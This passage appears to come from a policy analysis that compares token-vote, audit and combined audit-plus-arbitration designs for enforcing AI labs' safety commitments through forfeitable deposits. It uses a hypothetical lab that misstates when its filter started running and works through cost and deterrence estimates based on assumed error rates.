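Suppose Lab A launches its model in March with the filter off, turns the filter on a week later, and states in a published safety report that the filter was running from the start. The days below count from the end of the twelve months.

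| | Token vote | Audit alone | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the year | Nobody collects private records | An auditor whom Lab A did not choose collects logs and interviews staff | The same |
| Report | Someone posts a bond and reports "kept" | The auditor signs an opinion by day 60 | The auditor signs an opinion by day 60 |
| Challenge | Lab B objects within 30 days, and token holders vote | None | The labs and their staff have until day 90 to object |
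| Appeal | None | None | The arbitrators decide by day 150 |
| Payment | By about day 40 | Day 60 | A forfeit by day 150, or a refund after a year if no new evidence appears |

The voters would probably return the money, because their only evidence would be Lab A's safety report. The auditor might notice the March gap in the logs. If the auditor missed it, an audit-only design would return the deposit on day 60, while the combined design would still give an engineer ten months to speak up.

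To compare the designs more generally, take 1,000 claims like this one, 100 from labs that broke their promises and 900 from labs that kept them. Nobody has measured the error rates, so these are assumptions:

- The token vote catches 20 percent of breaches, mostly those that reach the press, and penalises 3 percent of honest labs. It costs $100,000 per claim.
- The audit catches 60 percent of breaches and penalises 2 percent of honest labs. It costs $2 million.
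- The combined design starts with the same audit. Late evidence then exposes a quarter of the breaches that the audit missed, and wrongly implicates another 1 percent of honest labs.
- Every accused lab appeals. The arbitrators clear three-quarters of the innocent ones, but also 10 percent of the guilty. The whole process costs an average of $3 million.

In the combined design, the audit and the late evidence together expose 70 of the 100 breaches, and 63 of those verdicts are upheld on appeal. Among honest labs, 3 percent are accused and 0.75 percent lose their deposit.

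| | Token vote | Audit alone | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed breaches, out of 100 | 80 | 40 | 37 |
| Wrongful forfeits, out of 900 honest labs | 27 | 18 | About 7 |
| Smallest deposit that deters a $100 million gain | $588 million | $172 million | $161 million |
| Expected cost to an honest lab with $500 million deposited | $15.1 million | $12 million | $6.75 million |

The third row uses the deterrence condition, (p − q)D ≥ G. Under the token vote, a $500 million deposit is too small, so a lab would do better on average by cheating. The real gap would be wider than the table shows, because more labs would cheat if they expected to get away with it. The last row adds the cost of the process to the expected loss from wrongful forfeits.

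### Which assumptions change the ranking

The combined design catches slightly more breaches than the audit only because of late evidence. If nobody ever came forward, it would catch 54 breaches instead of 63, fewer than the audit's 60, because the arbitrators would clear some guilty labs. To match the audit, late evidence has to expose about one in six of the breaches that the audit missed. There are no good figures for how often lab employees would report a breach, so the assumed reporting rate is the least certain number in the calculation. The advantage on wrongful forfeits is more certain, because it depends mainly on the arbitrators being able to recognise an innocent lab.

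The risk of a bad auditor is a better argument for combining the methods than the small difference in the table. Suppose Lab A hired its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the usual rules, and the auditor reported only 20 percent of breaches. With an audit alone, the smallest effective deposit would rise to $556 million, so $500 million would no longer deter cheating. The combined design would still catch 36 percent of breaches, and a deposit of $284 million would be enough.

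Holding the deposits for a second year without interest would cost each lab another $25 million. This would bring the cost of the combined design to about $32 million for an honest lab, far more than the audit alone. The labs should therefore keep the deposits in safe, interest-paying assets, such as short-term government debt, and each lab should receive the interest on its own money.

The token vote would work much better for a promise that voters could check. If Lab A had promised to publish a safety report by 1 June, voters might catch 95 percent of breaches and penalise only 1 percent of honest labs, at a twentieth of the cost of an audit. Those figures don't account for bribery. The Block valued all the UMA tokens in circulation at $30.8 million in 2026, so the labs could trust a vote only with a much smaller deposit.

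### Is it still automatic?

An agreement that allows an auditor 60 days, and perhaps arbitrators another 90, doesn't look very automatic, because people make every important decision and the program only moves the money at the end.

That is a fair description, but it also applies to arrangements people usually call automatic. A bank employee reads the documents for a letter of credit. The pandemic bonds had a mathematical trigger but still needed a company to do the calculation and a committee to divide the money. The program takes over collecting the money, which matters a great deal to Lab B.

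The program can also enforce deadlines on the people who decide. If the auditor hasn't signed an opinion by day 60, the program could withhold the fee and pass the case to a second auditor who has been receiving copies of the records. This is safer than treating a missing opinion as a finding that the lab kept or broke its commitment.

The blockchain is harder to justify, because a bank that both labs trusted could do the same job. A smart contract is more useful if the labs are in rival countries and each suspects that the other's government could pressure any bank they chose.

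With either arrangement, someone must be able to pause a payment if the auditor's signing key is stolen. That power could be misused, because Lab A would benefit from a permanent pause. The labs could require two of the three arbitrators to approve a pause, and make each pause expire after 30 days, which should be long enough to ask the auditor whether it made the signature.
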